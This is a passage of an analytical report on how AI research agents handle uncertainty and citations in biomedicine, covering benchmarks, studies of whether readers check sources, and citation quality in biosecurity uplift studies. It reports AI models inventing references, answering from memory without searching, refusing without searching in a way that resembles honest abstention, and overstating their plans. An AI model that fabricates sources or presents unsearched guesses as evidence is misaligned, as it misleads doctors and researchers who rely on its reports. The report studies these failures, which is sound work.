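A judge gives each criterion a verdict of 1 if the answer meets it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it does not. For the "must avoid" criteria, 1 means that the answer avoided the behavior. Then:

score = sum of (weight × verdict) ÷ sum of weights

Jeong counts a question as "solved" if the score is at least 0.5, so an agent can be credited with "solving" a question that science has not answered.

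In this example, an answer that acknowledged both gaps and avoided both errors would earn 11 of the 18 points, or 0.61. It would count as a solve even if it named no mechanism or source. Jeong argues that evasive answers lose credit on the "must mention" and "must ground" criteria, but here those carry only 7 points. General caution is still not enough, because the answer has to name the specific gaps. GLM-5.1 rarely did, scoring 5.5 out of 100 on the "must acknowledge" criteria, compared with 77.7 on "must avoid".

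The fixed checklist made model judges much more consistent with one another. The Spearman correlation between their scores was 0.35 when they rated answers freely on a few broad qualities and 0.82 when they used the checklist, where 1 means they rank the answers identically. This shows that the judges apply the criteria similarly, but not that medical experts would choose those criteria. A criterion can also go out of date, as the one about Alzheimer's trials will when such a trial begins.

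### How agents handled open questions

The table shows the solve rates on the 657 hardest questions and on the 423 of them that form the frozen core.

| Agent | 423 questions | 657 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 28.8% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.6% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.5 without tools | 55.6% | 60.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0% (by selection) | 26.6% |
| GLM-5.1 without tools | 19.9% | 30.8% |

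The three commercial agents' average scores on the frozen core range only from 0.39 to 0.53, so the pass mark exaggerates the differences among them. The agents' order stayed the same when Claude Opus 4.7 regraded the answers, and no solve rate moved by more than 4.1 points.

On 525 questions from documents that set research priorities, GLM-5.1 used no tools in 65% of its answers, DeepSeek-V4 in 62%, and Qwen3.6 in 22%. GLM-5.1 also made no real attempt at 69% of these questions, and DeepSeek-V4 at 62%, so many of the answers without tools were probably refusals.

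An agent that refuses a question without having searched has no basis for reporting that the evidence is unsettled, though its refusal may look like honest abstention. On a broader set of 1,969 questions, DeepSeek-V4 instead attempted nearly all of them but used no tools for 31%, answering those from memory. The auditor can detect both problems in the log and should count an abstention as correct only if the agent searched first.

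### Did the tools help?

Jeong concludes that tools gave no measurable advantage, because the confidence intervals with and without them overlap, but overlap is a weak test of a difference. GPT-5.5 gained 5.9 points from tools on the 657 questions, which exceeds the 95% margin of about 5.2 points on that difference, even if the two sets of answers are treated as separate samples. The gain is probably real, though Jeong combined two separate passes to get the figure with tools. GPT-5.5's four-point gain on the 423 questions and GLM-5.1's four-point loss on the 657 could both be due to chance.

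The choice of questions also biases the results against tools, because GLM-5.1 had tools when its failures helped define the set of 657 questions. The set therefore excludes questions that GLM-5.1 could answer only with tools but keeps those it could answer only without them. GPT-5.5, the model that gained from tools, played no part in the selection.

The checklist may also miss some of the benefit of tools. The judge reads the answer and the record of tool calls, but not the cited papers, so a reference recalled from memory can earn the "must ground" points. The Alzheimer's checklist's example of suitable evidence is a 2013 paper that a model may well be able to cite without searching. GLM-5.1 scored 19.3 out of 100 on these criteria without tools and 17.1 with them. Blocking the tools also does not affect answers for which GLM-5.1 would not have used them.

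Access to ten biomedical databases therefore added few or no checklist points for two models. But retrieval clearly helped on the specialist questions that She and colleagues used, and it made citations far more relevant in Saglain's test.

*BioStudyBench* (2026) separates the effects of tools and memory more cleanly. It starts from 404,019 PubMed records that first became public between July and September 2026 and screens out findings that GPT-6 Sol could predict from the question alone. Each model attempts the final 25 tasks three times with data and tools and three times from prior knowledge. Screening out predictable findings favors tools, whereas Jeong's selection works against them. The tasks also involve analyzing data more than reading papers.

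### What laboratories measure

OpenAI's life-science benchmark, *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues), grades how models handle uncertainty but does not measure calibration. It has 750 tasks written by scientists, with an average of 25 grading criteria each and a pass mark of 70%. One task asks for a targeted therapy for a patient with cervical cancer. A criterion worth six points requires the answer to identify a particular drug as an option while acknowledging that it is not yet an established standard of care for that cancer. The caveat earns nothing without the recommendation, so it is harder to score well by hedging than on OpenBioRQ's checklist.

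OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind, the company's model for biology research, scored 44.8% on tasks that require handling uncertainty and caveats, while GPT-5.5 scored 29.3%. The gap is almost the same on tasks that require actionable output (44.7% and 29.1%), so GPT-Rosalind's advantage was not specific to uncertainty. The uncertainty scores reflect whether an answer contains the expected caveats, but not how often the model is right when it sounds sure.

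OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes further tests of medicinal chemistry, genomics, laboratory work and biological risk. None of them measures calibration or abstention.

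## Whether readers check the citations, and what checking does for them

Readers can catch an agent's errors by checking its citations, but in the two studies that logged what people did with sourced health answers, most people opened few links or none.

### What a reader has to do

To catch an error through a citation, a reader has to notice the citation, open it, find the relevant passage, understand it, and change their mind if it doesn't support the claim. The failures that auditors find can stop the reader at any of these steps.

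| Step | What can stop the reader |
|---|---|
| Notice the citation | The claim has none, or one reference covers a whole paragraph |
| Open the source | The link is dead, the paper doesn't exist, or the publisher charges for access |
| Find the passage | The citation points to a whole paper, and the evidence is in one of its tables |
| Understand the passage | The source supports only part of the claim, such as the effect in adults but not in adolescents |
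| Change their mind | The claim sounds right, so the reader assumes that only the reference is wrong |

A fabricated reference is fairly easy to catch, because a reader who tries to open it finds nothing. A wrong PMID opens a real article, so the reader has to read at least the title. Partial support, which was much more common than either in Jeong's audit, takes the most work to detect. The reader has to find the passage and compare its patients and outcomes with those in the claim. Even a reader who checks the citations carefully cannot detect a one-sided selection of studies that way.

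Checking also takes time. The three pharmacists in the study by Ryan and colleagues took an average of 18 minutes to check an answer with 16 claims. At that speed, a report with 40 claims would take 45 minutes, longer than an agent usually takes to write one.

### How many readers open a source

In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026), 57 people read a simulated chatbot conversation about coffee and heart health. The chatbot gave three answers, each with two links. One answer contained a planted factual error, but the linked pages were accurate. Participants then answered three true-or-false questions and earned a small bonus for each correct response, so they had a reason to check.

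Even so, 38 of the 57 (67%) opened no links. The linked pages contained only short, relevant excerpts, which are far easier to check than a full paper.

Some participants explained why they rarely open links. One used chatbots to get information in one place and would have gone to Google if they had wanted to visit other pages. Another did not open the links but was satisfied because the chatbot had supplied them. Others open links only to learn more about a topic. A few blamed the study, including the need to switch between tabs, so people might click somewhat more or less often in ordinary use.

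Participants also had trouble understanding the answers. One read a correct answer that listed headache and fatigue as symptoms, reasoned that these could cause dizziness, and got the question wrong. Another reached the right answer by misapplying a false statement from the chatbot.

Degachi and colleagues tested whether the chatbot's manner affects checking by using a scientific style in half the conversations and a friendly one, with emojis and jokes, in the other half. Participants loaded source pages more often with the friendly version, but this result is fragile because four people loaded pages more than 20 times each. The researchers' statistical model assumes much less variation than that, which can make chance differences look significant. The style had no detectable effect on how many different links people opened or how many questions they got right.

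In a smaller study, *Will Gen Z users look for evidence to verify QA System-generated answers?*, Gayen, Demner-Fushman and Gupta (2025) tested page layout instead. They recruited eight summer interns, from incoming college freshmen to graduate students. Each intern read eight health scenarios, each with a sourced answer, and then chose what to do. In a scenario about elbow pain, the options included resting the elbow, asking a doctor for a steroid injection and asking for a referral to a surgeon.

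The researchers made eight layouts by varying where the references appeared, whether links had icons, and how the page displayed pictures. They rotated the layouts so that each intern saw each layout once. Only three interns consistently opened links, and they were also the only ones who did not trust the answers. No layout consistently got the other interns to open links.

### Did checking improve their decisions?

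The three interns who consistently opened links each chose the best option in five of the eight scenarios, while the other five interns averaged 3.2. Gayen and colleagues conclude that studying the evidence is associated with better decisions and call for a larger study to confirm this.

The interns chose whether to check, so the association does not show that checking caused the better decisions. People who distrust an answer may also read it more carefully and think longer before acting. Two of the three spent at least 40 minutes in total on the scenarios, while everyone else spent 5 to 15 minutes. Health literacy doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the three averaged about the same score as the others on a test of it.

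The published logs give more reason for doubt. Nearly half of the gap between the two groups comes from a single scenario in which nobody opened a link. All three link-openers chose the best option there, but only one of the other five did. Across all the scenarios, the three link-openers made the best choice in 9 of the 16 cases where they opened a link and in 6 of the 8 where they did not. These results fit the idea that they were simply more careful readers. The results don't show that checking hurt them, because they may have opened links mainly when a question was hard.

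The result also depends on which interns count as link-openers. One intern opened 19 links in one scenario and none in the other seven, and had the lowest score. Comparing the three interns who clicked most with the other five reduces the gap to almost nothing (4.0 against 3.8).

Finally, the researchers had written the answers from reliable sources, so readers who checked the links would probably have found few errors. At most, the study tests whether reading sources helps people understand a good answer, not whether it helps them reject a bad one.

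Some other evidence suggests that checking helps. Degachi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which people were more accurate, and relied on a language model more appropriately, when they clicked on its links. If those people also chose whether to click, the same objection applies. A convincing experiment would plant errors in a report and randomly assign some readers to open particular citations, then compare how many errors each group caught and how long it took. The coffee study included planted errors, but its analysis compared the two styles of chatbot, not people who clicked with people who didn't.

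### What citations do to trust

The evidence on trust is much stronger because researchers can randomize who sees citations. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran an experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants saw responses from Google's AI Overviews to nine search questions, mostly about public policy, and rated them on qualities such as accuracy and completeness. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the responses with no references, with valid references, or with references that were broken, invalid or invented.

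References raised both trust and willingness to share the response, and invalid references raised them as much as valid ones did.

References may raise trust less for medical questions, but this study isn't enough to tell. When Li and Aral analyzed each of the nine questions separately, references significantly raised trust for only three, and the questions about adult vaccines and universal healthcare were not among them. Only the vaccine question asked for medical information, and each single-question analysis has much less data than the whole experiment, so it could easily miss a real effect.

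References also led people to click more and spend longer on the results. Some of the extra clicking is unsurprising, since the references added links. But if many participants had opened the invalid references and lowered their trust, average trust should have been higher with valid references than with invalid ones. Either too few people checked to affect the average, or checking did not lower their trust.

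In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from a commercial chatbot with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. People trusted the answers more when there were citations, even random ones, but those who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

Ding and colleagues predicted this pattern from the idea that people don't monitor what they trust. By that reasoning, distrust leads to checking, as it may have with the three interns. But checking could also lead to distrust, if people opened a random citation and saw that it was irrelevant. Comparing people who opened relevant citations with people who opened random ones would help separate the two explanations.

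In Li and Aral's experiment, by contrast, people who trusted the AI results more also clicked more, though they spent less time on them. The two findings may reflect different behavior. People can click on a result to read more about a topic, as some participants in the coffee study said, whereas those who check a citation may already have doubts.

### What happens when an answer shows its confidence

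Li and Aral also tested highlighting that shows how confident the model is in each part of a response. They randomly assigned each highlighted response one of two versions. One marked only low-confidence text, in orange, and the other also marked high-confidence text, in green. Both versions lowered trust compared with no highlighting, and the orange-only version lowered it more. The same was true for the vaccine and healthcare questions. Neither version used green alone, so it is unclear whether marking high-confidence text lowers trust by itself.

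Lower trust is useful if readers lose trust in the claims that are wrong. The experiment measured trust in the whole response, so it can't show whether they did. But people who saw the highlighting clicked less and spent less time on the results than people who saw none, so it apparently did not lead them to go to the sources.

This is a problem for developers who want an agent to report its uncertainty, because readers may trust a report that states its uncertainty less than an equally accurate one that doesn't, and they may not check the citations in either.

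### How doctors say they check

Super, Bawa and Asan (2026), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, interviewed 15 primary care physicians in the United States and the Netherlands who had all used language models in their practice. The physicians described comparing answers with their own knowledge and gut feeling, rereading them, and challenging the model with further questions. Some also looked at the references.

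These habits differ a lot in which errors they can catch. One doctor, treating a very sick patient, looked up a rare disease that a model had suggested and found in his guidebook that the model was right. This was a real check because the guidebook is independent of the model. Another doctor prefers Perplexity because it shows its sources, and he becomes suspicious when it cites a website he considers unreliable. This can expose a poor source, but not a citation to the wrong paper in a respected journal. Challenging the model can also add errors, as when ChatGPT invented two papers in response to a follow-up question from Bencze and colleagues.

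Gut feeling works best in a field the doctor knows well, but doctors often use these tools for questions outside that field. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that, in a study of 271 million queries to OpenEvidence, about 70% of surgeons' questions were about non-surgical topics.

The doctors may also check less than they said they did in the interviews. Five of the 15 had a significant IT role or specialist IT knowledge, so they were probably more alert to the tools' faults than most of their colleagues.

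*The Verification Gap* surveyed medical trainees and professionals in Pakistan about what they would do after finding one fabricated reference in AI-generated content. 54.2% said they would continue using the content, and only 26.5% said they would verify everything that remained. The question was hypothetical, but the responses are worrying. The audits showed that citation failures tend to cluster in particular answers, so one fabricated reference is a good reason to suspect others.

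Doctors also have trouble judging a text's accuracy from how it reads. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a *Journal of Medical Internet Research* study in which 20 emergency and trauma doctors at four German hospitals each read four abstracts written by GPT-5. Half the abstracts made accurate claims, and half made false claims with plausible explanations. The doctors intended to act on the abstract in 31 of 40 ratings of accurate abstracts (78%) and 23 of 40 ratings of false ones (58%).

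The doctors accepted true abstracts more often than false ones by 20 percentage points, which is not a trivial gap, although Yesil describes the two rates as almost the same. The odds that a doctor would act were 2.55 times as high for a true abstract as for a false one, with a 95% interval from 0.96 to 6.73. The doctors may therefore have had some ability to tell them apart, though the study is too small to be sure. They had no reliable cue in the writing, since they gave true and false abstracts nearly the same scores for accuracy, precision, structure and grammar.

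The study measured doctors' stated intentions, not how they treated patients. It also tested how they judge a text, not whether they open its sources. Even so, accepting more than half of the false abstracts is a poor result for a profession responsible for catching such errors. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) quotes a 2024 policy from the US Federation of State Medical Boards that holds physicians accountable for any harm from their use of AI.

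### Designs that make checking easier

If most readers won't spend 45 minutes checking a report, developers can try to make each check take seconds. *From Fluent to Verifiable*, the position paper mentioned earlier, proposes claim-level auditability for research agents, which means that a reader can go straight from any claim to its evidence. Designers have several ways to provide this, but there is little evidence that any of them changes what readers do.

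The simplest way to try to encourage checking is to put references after each sentence instead of at the end of the answer. The interns' logs allow a rough test. They opened at least one link in 8 of the 32 cases where references followed each sentence, and in 12 of the 32 where references came at the end. Adding icons to the links didn't help either (9 of 32, compared with 11 of 32 for plain text links). Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but they give no sign that either change encourages checking. The interns also preferred to see the whole answer without interruptions, and their least favorite layout put references after each sentence.

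Sentence-level references still show which claim each source is cited for, which helps auditors and any reader who has already decided to check.

A link to the exact passage saves the reader from searching the whole paper. But in the study by Vladika and colleagues, GPT-4o sometimes chose the wrong passage. A reader sent to the wrong passage may conclude that the paper doesn't support the claim, or may give up. Showing the few best matches would make this less likely but give the reader more to read. The study measured how well the passages matched, but not whether the links made readers faster or more accurate.

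If a report quotes the evidence beside each claim, readers don't have to open the source. In the report on the migraine drug, the quotation might read "migraine days fell by 4.2 a month in adults", and a reader could see that it doesn't support the claim about adolescents. If the quotation stopped before "in adults", though, it would make the faulty claim more convincing. Software should therefore copy the quotation from the source, as Metropolitansky and Larson's tool does, and include enough of the surrounding text to show the limits of the finding.

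Quotations might also create unearned trust, as references do. Degachi and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations made people rely too much on AI, including one in which users found ChatGPT's explanations convincing even when wrong. They also cite Fok and Weld, who argue that an explanation improves people's reliance on AI only to the extent that it helps them verify the answer. By that standard, a quotation from the source is better than the agent's own explanation of why the source supports the claim.

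The most ambitious design shows contradictions. Beside the claim that the drug works, the report could quote one trial that supports it and two that contradict it. Unlike the other designs, this could alert a reader to a one-sided conclusion, if the agent found the opposing trials. Liu and colleagues found that conflict notices made models slightly more accurate, but they did not test the notices on human readers.

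The closest evidence on people comes from the study by Huang and colleagues, in which specialists judged claims more accurately after reviewing an agent's evidence against their own verdicts. But the specialists were paid to respond each time the agent disagreed with them, and an ordinary reader could ignore the disagreement.

General warnings seem less promising. Degachi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a chatbot's limitations did not change users' trust, but the assertiveness of its writing did. They suggest that a chatbot could prompt users to check doubtful answers by changing its style according to its confidence, though this is only a proposal so far.

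### Unearned trust or a chance of correction?

There is currently better evidence that citations mostly create unearned trust than that they help readers correct mistakes. Two experiments that controlled which citations people saw found that bad citations raise trust. The evidence that checking improves decisions comes from people who chose to check, and in the interns' study the apparent benefit nearly disappears when the data are grouped differently.

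But a small minority of careful readers can be valuable if they all read the same report. Suppose a report has 50 links, and a third of its readers each open three at random. Each reader has a 2% chance of opening a particular faulty citation, but if 100 people read the report, the chance that at least one of them opens it is about 87%. That person still has to recognize the problem and tell the others, which is possible with a published review or a hospital guideline.

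An agent usually writes its report for one person, who can't rely on anyone else to check it. It makes more sense for that reader to pick the two or three claims their decision depends on and read the passages cited for them than to open links at random.

Improving citations is a better remedy for unearned trust than removing them, because the extra trust does most harm when the citations are bad. Removing them would also take evidence away from the readers who do check, and auditors could no longer measure whether the sources support the claims. But if invalid references raise readers' trust as much as valid ones, developers gain little user trust by fixing them. The pressure to fix them therefore has to come from audits, and the citations have to be checked before the report reaches the reader.

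## What faithful citation does to uplift

If most readers never open a citation, better citations may hardly change an agent's uplift. Researchers measure uplift as how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a standard for reporting safety tests of AI models, quotes a similar definition that compares the AI with tools such as internet search.

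### The agent's score and the user's score

Suppose an agent answers 85% of a set of medical questions correctly on its own. Doctors answer 50% correctly with ordinary search and 70% with the agent, so the uplift is 20 percentage points. The agent's score alone does not determine the uplift. The doctors may have asked vaguer questions than those in the test, missed the relevant sentence in a long report, or overruled a correct answer. On other questions, they may have noticed the agent's mistakes and answered correctly.

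Medical researchers want to know whether an agent will help them reach correct conclusions, and biosecurity assessors want to know whether a model would enable someone without training to do dangerous work they couldn't do otherwise. A high test score could lead either group to expect more uplift than people actually get.

Citations matter here because a user who doesn't know the answer needs a way to tell the agent's right claims from its wrong ones.

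### A simple model

The number of errors that a user ends up relying on depends on how many there are and how many the user catches:

errors acted on = N × e × (1 − c × d)

Here N is the number of claims the person uses, e is the share that are wrong, c is the share the person checks, and d is the chance that a check catches an error. All the inputs below are invented. The person uses 100 claims, of which 15% are wrong.

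| Share checked (c) | Chance that a check catches an error (d) | Errors acted on | Chance that ten claims are all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 14.3 | 21% |
| 80% | 0.9 | 4.2 | 65% |
| 80% | 0.3 | 11.4 | 30% |

A careful reader acts on 4.2 errors if the checks usually work but on 11.4 if the checks rarely work, which is closer to the careless reader's 14.3.

The last column covers a task that fails if any one of ten claims is wrong, such as a treatment plan that depends on ten facts about a patient's drugs. It assumes errors are independent and that a reader who catches an error finds the right answer. On such tasks, a moderate difference in the error rate becomes a large difference in the success rate.

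Citation quality affects d. If a report misstates a trial's result but links to that trial, a reader who opens the link can see the mistake. If the link leads to an unrelated paper, the reader learns only that the reference is wrong and may still believe the claim.

Even perfect links can't raise d to 1, because some false claims match their sources. Suppose a third of the 15 errors come from papers that are themselves mistaken. Opening those papers would only reassure the reader, so d would fall from 0.9 to 0.6. The careful reader would then act on 7.8 errors instead of 4.2.

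Bad citations also make true claims look doubtful. If 16% of the 85 true claims cite the wrong paper, a reader who checks 80% of all claims will find about 11 true ones that seem unsupported. With d at 0.9, the same reader also catches about 11 false claims. A reader who discards everything that fails a check throws away roughly one true claim for every false one. A careless reader, who checks 5%, finds fewer than one such true claim, so careful readers lose far more true claims this way.

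They can avoid it by looking for a better source each time, but that takes longer. At the pace of the pharmacists in the study by Ryan and colleagues, checking 80 claims would already take 90 minutes. After several unsuccessful checks, a reader might also check less, which would lower c.

In the model, all claims are equally important and people choose at random which ones to check. Someone who checks only the three claims that a decision depends on can do much better than the model predicts for a c of 3%.

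### Novices working on a computer

A study of computer-based tasks, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found the largest gains. It gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments difficult questions and coding problems relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. One group could use the internet without AI, while the other also had several leading models from 2025, including Google's deep research agent, limited to one request per hour.

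The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was roughly three and a half times as high, rising from about 5% to just over 17%. The abstract misreports the odds ratio as 4.16 times more accurate. On three of the four question sets with expert results, novices with AI outscored the experts, who had no AI and at most 30 minutes per question.

The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. On two of the question sets, the models scored 0.49 and 0.61, while the novices using them scored 0.25 and 0.42. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a public set of very hard questions, on which the novices with AI beat even the best model. But a few participants had found some of those questions posted in full online, so this result may not show that novices and AI worked well together.

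Most participants with AI (83.1%) tried to verify its outputs, and 51.9% expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues got these figures mostly by having language models label what participants wrote. The percentages match counts out of 77, which is more than the number of people in the study, so some people were probably counted more than once. Someone who tried to verify one claim would also count the same as someone who tried to verify them all, so 83.1% is not a value for c.

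Whatever checking participants with AI did left many errors in place. When they were completely confident in an answer, they scored about 0.45 on average, compared with about 0.35 for equally confident participants without AI. So AI improved their calibration, but they were still badly overconfident.

Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. People may have lost points by overruling correct answers, which would fit the models' better scores on their own. But the association doesn't show that deferring helped, because people may also have deferred more on questions that were easy for the models.

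AI made no significant difference on one of the eight sets of tasks (0.53 with AI, 0.58 without). The researchers had given every participant the key published paper for that set. They suggest that participants therefore had to interpret one document rather than search the literature. If they are right, some of the uplift elsewhere came from AI helping participants find the right source, which a good citation also does. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions for this set.

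### Novices working in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) found much less uplift when people had to do the work by hand. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use the internet alone or with AI. Over eight weeks, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the main sequence of tasks (P = 0.759).

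That is four people against five, so the trial can't rule out a useful effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After seeing the results, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The AI group also tended to get further through the tasks.

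Wrong answers seem to have been part of the problem, since the AI models often gave incorrect technical details on one task. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often. In terms of the model above, AI made participants faster without lowering the number of errors they acted on.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognize a wrong or incomplete answer, or to decide what to ask next. All participants had four hours of training in using AI, which covered ways to reduce invented answers. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

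Better citations would have solved only some of this. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because some manual skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading, however well the text is cited.

A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory came closer to testing a deep research agent. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a common, harmless procedure to carry out. Five had only the internet, while the other five also had ChatGPT and were encouraged to use its deep research mode. After two attempts, four people in the AI group and three in the internet group had finished all the steps. A final test confirmed the intended result for three of those four and two of those three.

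A difference of one person is not meaningful with groups of five, where even five successes against two would not have been statistically significant. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which would tend to hide a difference between the groups.

The observations are more useful than the counts. In earlier trials of the setup, a version of ChatGPT that could see and hear kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Anyone could check this by looking, but such errors still caused substantial confusion. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that the deep research setup seemed to fix the problem, but its long answers slowed people down. A long report can therefore reduce uplift even if everything in it is correct.

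These three studies compared people who had AI with people who didn't, and none varied citation quality. We can therefore only infer the effect of faithful citations on uplift from how people handled right and wrong answers in general.

### What system cards add

Developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Recent ones include comments from experts who have used the models for hours. The experts quoted in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 called the model a very reliable partner for reviewing literature. But they also found that some of its figures "proved to be guesses", some estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and it overstated what its plans could achieve.

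Anthropic observed that users who know how to challenge the model catch its errors more often, while others carry them forward. This suggests that d depends on the user as well as on the citation. In a defensive planning exercise, graders couldn't reliably tell specialists' plans from those of other biologists when both had the model's help. The specialists' remaining advantage was spotting technical drawbacks the model had not flagged.

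The next version also had problems with sources. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic says the model cites literature "with only shallow contextual relevance" and overestimates how new minor variations are. This sounds like the partial support that Jeong found to be common, though the quoted passages give no rate for it.

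Even so, the model appears to have become more useful. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Nobody redid the work to check these estimates, but if they are even roughly right, uplift can grow a lot while poor citation persists.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that tested early versions of OpenAI models, was more positive about how models handle sources, describing them as "elegantly synthesizing conflicting literature". But a good synthesis can still cite the wrong papers, and testers can miss these errors unless they check each claim against its source.

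### How much do bad citations limit uplift?

Citation errors may limit uplift because a novice who can't recognize a wrong answer has to look it up, and a citation to the wrong paper makes that harder. The laboratory study and Anthropic's observation about who catches errors are both consistent with this explanation.

But bad citations can only mislead people who open them. In the invented example, the benefit of better citations depends almost entirely on how much the user checks.

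| Citations and share of claims that are wrong | Errors acted on if the user checks 5% | Errors acted on if the user checks 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Poor citations (d = 0.3), 15% wrong | 14.8 | 11.4 |
| Good citations (d = 0.9), 15% wrong | 14.3 | 4.2 |
| Poor citations (d = 0.3), 7.5% wrong | 7.4 | 5.7 |

Better citations prevent half an error for the user who checks little, while halving the agent's error rate prevents more than seven. For the careful user, better citations help more than halving the error rate does. Most people in the studies of citation clicking resembled the first user, so for them the agent's accuracy probably matters far more than its citations.

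Zhang and colleagues' results strengthen this objection. If the model is right much more often than the user, a user who accepts its answers will do well, however bad the citations are. Even unfaithful citations may increase uplift by encouraging users to trust and accept the answers, though the same trust would do harm if the model were less accurate.

However, a user who always defers to the agent can't score higher than the agent does, and gets no warning about which answers are wrong. The agent's average score is little reassurance to a doctor deciding on one patient's treatment. Faithful citations are most valuable to users like this doctor, who have a reason to check and enough knowledge to understand what they find.

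### Are the errors a safety margin?

Better citations help anyone who checks them, whatever their intent. This may seem like a reason for developers not to rush to fix citations in biology, since errors also hinder people who want to cause harm.

The errors currently play a part in safety judgments. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed its higher threshold for biological and chemical risk, which concerns replacing scarce human experts, partly because the model was poorly calibrated and tended to make mistakes that only someone with significant expertise would catch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that several of the same weaknesses remained and limit how far the model can substitute for experts.

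An assessor can reasonably count these weaknesses when describing what a model can do today. Relying on them to last is less reasonable, because developers are trying to remove them and ordinary users want them to succeed. *Section 2*, an online summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, reports that in one trial the work of people using Claude Mythos Preview contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using Claude Opus 4.6. Progress isn't always steady, since the figure for the still older Opus 4.5 was 5.6, but failures fell by about a third with a single new model.

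Some citation errors are easy to fix. Rao and colleagues built a link checker that removed nearly all of GPT-5.1's failing links without needing a new model. Citations to the wrong paper are harder to eliminate, but a developer who can check a claim against its source during an audit can also do so before the user sees the report.

The weaknesses persisted from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2, but the two releases were only ten weeks apart, so this may not mean they are difficult to fix. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 remains below the higher threshold, but doubts that Anthropic's testing would reveal a sudden improvement in advance.

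Deliberately leaving citations bad would also be a poor way to prevent misuse. It would hinder every doctor and researcher who checks a source, but have little effect on anyone who accepts the agent's answers without checking. Developers have more selective methods. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the version open to everyone has strong biology safeguards, and organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for the other version. These restrictions depend on the subject and the user, so they can stay in place as citations improve.

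An assessor could ask whether the risk would still be acceptable if all the citations were faithful and users caught most of the errors. If not, the judgment that the risk is acceptable depends on a fault that the next release may not have.

### The missing trial

A trial could measure the effect of citation quality directly by giving people the same report with different references. The report should answer harmless questions that recent systematic reviews have settled, such as whether a certain exercise program lowers LDL cholesterol. The researchers would plant the same errors in every copy, such as a changed number or patient age, and randomly assign people to four groups.

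| Group | What participants receive |
|---|---|
| Search only | The internet, without AI or the report |
| No citations | The report with its references removed, and the internet |
| Good citations | The report with each reference leading to the paper the claim is about, and the internet |
| Wrong-paper citations | The same as the good-citations group, but with some references leading to real papers on other subjects |

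The main comparison is between the last two groups, which differ only in where the links lead. No reference can support a planted error, but in the good-citations group the reference links to the paper with the correct number, so a reader who opens it can discover the mistake. The search-only group provides the baseline for uplift, and all participants should have the same amount of time.

The researchers should also randomly require half the people in the two groups with citations to open the sources for a fixed set of claims. This avoids the self-selection in the interns' study and keeps the trial to a practical size. Suppose the trial measures whether each person acts on one planted error, and good citations raise d from 0.3 to 0.9. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 500 people per group if readers check 5% of claims, about 70 if they check 30%, and fewer than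 20 if they check 80%. These values of d are invented, so a pilot would have to come first. Hong and colleagues' experience shows how badly wrong planning assumptions can hurt a trial.

The researchers should record the share of planted errors that end up in people's final answers, the share of true claims people reject, their overall score, their confidence and the time they take. If only the errors were counted, a reader who rejected everything would look perfect. The researchers should also log which sources each person opens, to estimate c and d and test whether the formula predicts the number of errors people act on. A few of the false claims should match a source that is itself mistaken, to show how often a faithful citation wrongly reassures people.

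The study should include both novices and medical researchers, and randomize each group separately, because the same citation may be far more useful to someone who can understand the paper. The main analysis should compare people by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they clicked on the citations. McCaslin and colleagues wrote their checklist mainly for tests of models, but several items apply here too. The researchers should describe how they recruited participants, report the uncertainty in the results, and state which findings would count against their conclusions and whether they decided this in advance.

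Biosecurity assessors could use the results without giving anyone a dangerous task, because the trial measures how people check claims. Someone with a strong motive might check more than a paid volunteer does, and the group required to open sources would give some idea of how much that matters. If good citations made no difference even to that group, assessors could largely ignore citation quality when estimating uplift. If good citations helped only that group, developers who want more uplift for doctors and researchers would also have to get those users to open the sources.
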